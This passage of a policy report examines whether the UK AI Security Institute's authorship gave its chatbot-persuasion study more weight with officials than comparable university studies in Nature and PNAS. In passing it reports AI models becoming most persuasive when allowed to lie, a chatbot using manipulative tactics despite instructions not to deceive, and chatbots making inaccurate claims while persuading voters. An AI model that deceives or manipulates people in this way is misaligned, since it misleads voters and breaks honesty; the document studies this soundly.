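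AI companies have information that outsiders lack. AISI had to infer how two releases of GPT-4o differed, while OpenAI could check its own records. Developers can also test models before release and without the safeguards that make public chatbots refuse requests. For the risks it still tracks, OpenAI requires testing on a version that almost never refuses. Companies also hold records of misuse, such as those from the Iranian operatives' accounts that OpenAI shut down before the midterms.

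The published studies make little use of these advantages. Anthropic compared models by generation and did not isolate the effect of their training. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that Gemini's safety guardrails weakened its performance on health, which suggests that the researchers left the guardrails on. Someone misusing the model who got around the guardrails might get stronger results than the study found. With a paid account and enough participants, a university could have done most of what both companies did.

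Developers have published some unflattering findings about their own models. Anthropic reported that its models grew more persuasive with each generation and were most persuasive when allowed to lie. Google DeepMind reported manipulative tactics in about one in eleven replies from a chatbot it had told not to deceive. Both developers have been more open than AISI with some research materials. Anthropic published its arguments and ratings, and King says Google DeepMind released the materials needed to repeat its experiments, whereas AISI withholds most of the transcripts from its study of human experts. AISI is also not entirely separate from the industry, since an Anthropic employee co-wrote its study of voters and chatbots.

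One way to get the access without the conflict of interest is to let outsiders work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will do so: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on site, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. The organisations will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not persuasion, so OpenAI alone still interprets its records on what makes its chatbots persuasive.

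## Whether government authorship gave the findings more weight

Officials have an obvious reason to give AISI's research more weight than a company's, since AISI doesn't sell chatbots. But the Levers study was also unusually large, came out early as a preprint and had well-connected authors, any of which could explain its prominence. The fairest test is to compare it with otherwise similar studies that had no government authors.

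Two studies come close. One is an academic study of chatbots and voters that *Nature* published on 4 December 2025, the day the Levers study appeared in *Science*. The other is an experiment on AI-written messages that Kobi Hackenburg led before the Levers study and published in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences.

### The Nature study

David Rand is a senior author of both the Levers study and the Nature study *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. Hause Lin, first author of the Nature study, is also one of the Levers study's ten authors.

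Waldron (2026), in the Cornell University article *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, describes how researchers tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates in three real elections. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one side, then measured how the person's opinions and voting intentions had changed.

| Election | Participants | Shift among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate (points out of 100) |
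|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 for the pro-Harris chatbot, 1.51 for the pro-Trump chatbot |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 |

The American experiment took place two months before the vote. Conversations lasted about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly more supportive, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*.

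Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. That implies the advertisements had an effect of about one point, so the pro-Trump chatbot's effect was only about one and a half times theirs. The figure Rand gave Marketplace, three to four times, therefore fits the stronger of the two American results.

The Nature study has better evidence than the Levers study on whether facts drive persuasion. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that they do, mainly from instructions that produced more facts and from a correlation with a very wide interval. The Nature team stopped the chatbot from using facts and found that it became far less persuasive.

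The researchers also used an AI model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. Most were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that AI persuasion can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when researchers tell the models to be truthful. Nature Asia adds that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

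An election official who wanted to know whether a chatbot could win votes for a particular politician would have learned more from the university's Nature study than from the government's Levers study. The Nature study measured views of candidates, whereas the Levers study measured views on issues. When Hackenburg and colleagues collected topics for the Levers study from the polling company YouGov, they removed any that referred directly to individual people.

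### The PNAS study

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April and May 2024 in which 25,982 American adults each gave their views on one of ten policy issues. Most first read a 150-to-250-word message from one of 24 language models. A small group read a human-written message, and a control group read nothing.

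A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.77 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. The two most advanced models were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The researchers' best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times the size they assumed for the most advanced ones would move opinions by less than one additional point. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic, and the most advanced models already did this perfectly.

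None of the six authors lists AISI as an affiliation. The affiliations in the published paper are Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), the London School of Economics, Bocconi University and the non-profit Meedan. But the acknowledgements in the 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, list the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, among the funders. The acknowledgements also include thanks to Christopher Summerfield, later a senior author of the Levers study, for his comments, and to Felix Simon, who later criticised how people interpret it.

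AISI's funding complicates the comparison. This report counts any study that a state body funds, even in part, as a government study, so both papers qualify. One has AISI's name first on its title page, and the other mentions AISI in its acknowledgements. Comparing them can therefore test whether AISI's visible authorship made a difference, but not whether the state's involvement did.

The table sets out how the three studies differ on the points that might explain their use.

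| | Levers study | Nature study | PNAS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76,977 | 5,954 | 25,982 |
| What participants did | Talked with a chatbot about an issue | Talked with a chatbot about a candidate | Read one message about an issue |
| Preprint | July 2025 | None found | June 2024 |
| Journal publication | December 2025 | December 2025 | March 2025 |
| AISI's part | Five of ten authors | None reported | Part of the funding |
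| Known contributors to the International AI Safety Report | Hackenburg, Hewitt, Margetts | None | Hackenburg, Margetts |

### How official documents used the three studies

| Study | Official document | Degree of uptake | How the text names the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | AISI's Trends Report, December 2025 | Figure reused | As AISI's own research |
| Levers | John Slinger's question to ministers, December 2025 | Cited | University of Oxford |
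| Levers | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Figure reused | By its authors, under a graph |
| Levers | Şimşek's background report for three governments, June 2026 (advisory) | Cited | Not established |
| PNAS | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Figure reused | By reference number |
| Nature | None found | None found | Not applicable |

The Levers study appears in the most documents, but AISI contributed to two of the four, the Trends Report and the International AI Safety Report. The other two are an MP's question and an advisory report. The Nature and PNAS studies do not appear outside the International AI Safety Report, so excluding the documents AISI contributed to leaves a difference of two documents to none, which is too small to support a firm conclusion.

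Only AISI clearly presents the Levers study as government research. Readers of the other documents that cite it would not have seen AISI's name next to the findings, so if government authorship persuaded anyone, it must have been the people who chose the sources.

Government research can carry more weight when it comes from a regulator. The Dutch government cited the data protection authority's chatbot test as a reason for its talks with AI companies. None of the three studies reached that level of uptake.

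A study's weight also depends on whether the people who use it accept its main conclusion, not only on how often they cite it. The International AI Safety Report did not accept the Levers study's main conclusion, and emphasised model scale over post-training. It gave no more weight to the PNAS study, which it cites as one of eight sources for the claim that AI is at least as convincing as non-expert humans, without mentioning the finding that returns to model size diminish.

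The writers also seem to have handled the two studies' numbers in the same way. Their table gives the PNAS study's effect as 9 points, but the researchers estimated 5.77 for a model of average size. Most likely, the writers used the result for one of the strongest models, as they apparently did with the Levers study's 12 points. Their view of AISI did not lead them to follow its research more closely.

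### Sample size, timing and journal

Sample size is the most obvious rival explanation, because the Levers study had about 13 times as many participants as the Nature study and three times as many as the PNAS study. But sample size doesn't predict how often the International AI Safety Report cites the other experiments in its table. It cites the PNAS study, the second largest, less often than the two smallest.

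The number of questions a study answers is a better explanation than government authorship. The Levers study tested several influences on persuasion and measured how long the effects lasted, so a reviewer could cite it for several points, as Bengio and colleagues did. The PNAS study focused mainly on model size, and its main finding was that further growth would make single messages only slightly more persuasive.

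Government staff and computing power probably helped make this breadth possible. Government authorship could therefore have increased the study's influence partly through sample size and breadth, even if nobody gave AISI's name any special credit. A university team with the same staff and computing power might have had the same success.

The Nature study came out days after the International AI Safety Report's cut-off, which is enough to explain why it is missing from the Report's table. The Levers study met the deadline as a preprint. So the Nature study's absence is not evidence of whether the writers preferred government research.

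The PNAS study had been public for much longer than Hackenburg's other paper, so timing doesn't explain the difference between the two. An early preprint also didn't guarantee that officials would use a study, as Bentzen's briefing for the European Parliament shows.

Where the studies were published doesn't explain why the Report gave the Levers study so much attention. The Report cited it as a preprint, before *Science* had published it. The PNAS study was already in a journal but got less attention. Another of Rand's papers, the experiment on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2024 and got much less attention than the Levers study.

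For Slinger's question, publication in *Science* probably did matter, since he asked it only after Oxford had publicised the journal version.

### Shared authors and the secretariat

Researchers tend to cite work they know, and three of the Levers study's authors contributed to the International AI Safety Report as reviewers or advisers. The Nature study's best-known authors, Rand, Lin and Gordon Pennycook, are not on the Report's lists of contributors. The Report's writers still used two studies that Rand co-wrote, the conspiracy experiment and the Levers study.

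Hackenburg and Helen Margetts worked on both the Levers study and the PNAS study, so comparing the two is a better test. If their presence had been enough to get a study more space, the PNAS study should have benefited too. The remaining difference in contributors is Luke Hewitt, who co-wrote only the Levers study. Personal connections may still have helped get both papers into the table, but they don't explain well why the Levers study was cited six times and the PNAS study once.

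AISI's place in the secretariat is harder to account for, because none of the comparisons includes a study that one state body wrote and another, unconnected body assessed. The PNAS study is only a weak check. If AISI's staff in the secretariat had wanted to promote everything the institute had supported, they would have had a reason to promote that study too, but they might have cared less about a study that AISI had only helped to fund, or not known about the funding.

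The secretariat's role matters less outside the International AI Safety Report, and it had nothing to do with Slinger's question. But Şimşek cites both the Report and the Levers study, so he may have found the study through the Report. If so, an advantage that began in the secretariat would look like independent interest.

### Whom journalists credited

Officials often learn about research from the news. If government authorship gives findings authority, journalists would probably mention it, especially since it makes a good headline.

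The Guardian attributed the Levers results to the UK government's AI security body, but most of the other coverage emphasised the journals or Rand. 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* opens with the findings of a study in *Nature* and "a separate study" in *Science*, and introduces Rand as a Cornell professor and author of both. AFP also covered the two papers together and quoted Rand. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* leads with the journals too, but places Rand at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gizmodo credits the voter experiments to researchers led by Rand at Cornell.

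Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025) comes closest to explaining how the papers are related. It refers to two research teams "with some authors in common" and says one of the studies took place in the UK.

In Cornell's own article, Waldron names AISI, but as a group of colleagues with whom Rand had collaborated, while Oxford's announcement presented the study as joint work by its internet institute and AISI. Each university understandably put its own people first. The most likely reason for the pattern in the press is that reporters used whichever announcement reached them and quoted whoever was available. Rand could speak about both papers and compare the results with American political advertising.

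The joint coverage also makes it harder to trace how each study is used. Waldron begins by saying that chatbots in the two papers often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more, although the British participants rated issues rather than choosing between candidates. An official who repeats the 10-point figure could be relying on findings about the Canadian and Polish elections or about British opinions on housing. The official might credit Cornell, MIT, Oxford, AISI or a newspaper, and any of these would be at least partly right.

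American readers had a reason to prefer the academic study in Nature, because it was the one with American voters, who were choosing between Harris and Trump. A British government study has no obvious advantage with that audience. Bailey and Torres, writing for an American think tank less than three weeks after publication, mention both papers but describe the Nature experiment first, with its result for likely Trump voters.

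### How policymakers choose their sources

Research on how officials use evidence mostly concerns health and social policy, but it helps in judging these explanations. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*, by Kathryn Oliver and colleagues (2014), covered 145 studies. The most common obstacles were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. Collaboration between researchers and policymakers was the factor that most often helped.

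These findings favour AISI because it works inside a government department and can time its research to suit ministers, not because officials think state research is more reliable. A university team that worked closely with officials would have a similar advantage.

Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) studied officials' preferences more directly in *How Research Affects Policy*, using experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations and valued studies with larger samples more, but they didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. If British and European officials think similarly, the Levers study's 76,977 participants would have impressed them regardless of who ran it.

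David Cash and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argue that research influences decisions when people find it credible, relevant and legitimate. By legitimate, they mean that people think the process was fair to those with different values and interests. They warn that trying to increase one of these qualities often reduces another. For example, AISI's closeness to ministers makes its research more relevant in London, but may lead an opposition party or a foreign government to see it as less fair.

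These works explain why officials might use AISI's research, but none tested whether officials give the same finding more weight when it comes from a government rather than a university.

### The case for an advantage

The best argument that government authorship matters is that it gives researchers access to officials. A university researcher has to persuade someone in government to read a paper, whereas AISI's staff already work there and can get a hearing within days, as their letter to the Prime Minister showed.

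People who argue that government authorship gave the findings more weight can also point to private briefings, which a citation search misses. This is a fair point, but it would be hard to disprove, because it could be true whether or not the findings were cited. Supporting it would require records of who received which briefing, and most of those are not public.

Independence from industry can explain why an official would choose AISI's findings over a company's, but not over Cornell's, because the Nature study came from university researchers who don't appear to have been selling chatbots either.

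### The case against

The opposite argument is that AISI's name added little weight because few people used it. Slinger and most journalists credited the Levers study to others, and the minister responsible for AISI did not claim it. American lawmakers did not mention the study in their letters, despite its government authorship.

The record fits this view better than the claim that officials deferred to AISI. But it shows only that the text rarely mentioned government authorship. The people who selected the Levers study could see AISI's name at the top of the preprint and may have trusted the work more because of it.

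Another objection is that state authorship invites distrust. A government that studies how to change citizens' political opinions, and trains models to do it better, is easy to criticize even if its purpose is to protect people. Its ministers also have a direct interest in elections. If a government institute had published the Nature study's finding about right-leaning candidates shortly before an election, parties on the right could have called it an attack by the state. The same finding is easier to discuss on its merits when it comes from a university, though it could still draw that accusation.

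None of the officials who used the Levers study raised this objection, but anyone who distrusted the study could have left it out. A citation search cannot distinguish distrust from ignorance of the study, a missed deadline or a preference for evidence about deepfakes. The EU documents and the American letters can be explained without assuming distrust.

### What the comparison can and cannot separate

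The comparisons rule out the journal as the reason for the Levers study's place in the International AI Safety Report, and they suggest that shared authors are unlikely to explain the gap between Hackenburg's two papers. Timing is enough to explain the Nature study's absence, and the breadth of the Levers study is a good explanation for most of the remaining difference.

This evidence can't show whether AISI's name itself gave the findings more weight, because every paper with the name on its title page also had the staff, money and access that came with it. It also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of the secretariat's role in the document that used the study most.

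The next edition of the International AI Safety Report could provide a better test. It will be able to cite the Levers and Nature studies as journal articles of the same age, as well as AISI's 2026 study of expert persuaders. If it again gives the government studies much more space on questions that the academic ones answer equally well, breadth and timing will be weaker explanations. A direct experiment would be better still. Researchers could show officials the same summary with either AISI's or a university's name on it and ask how much they would rely on it.
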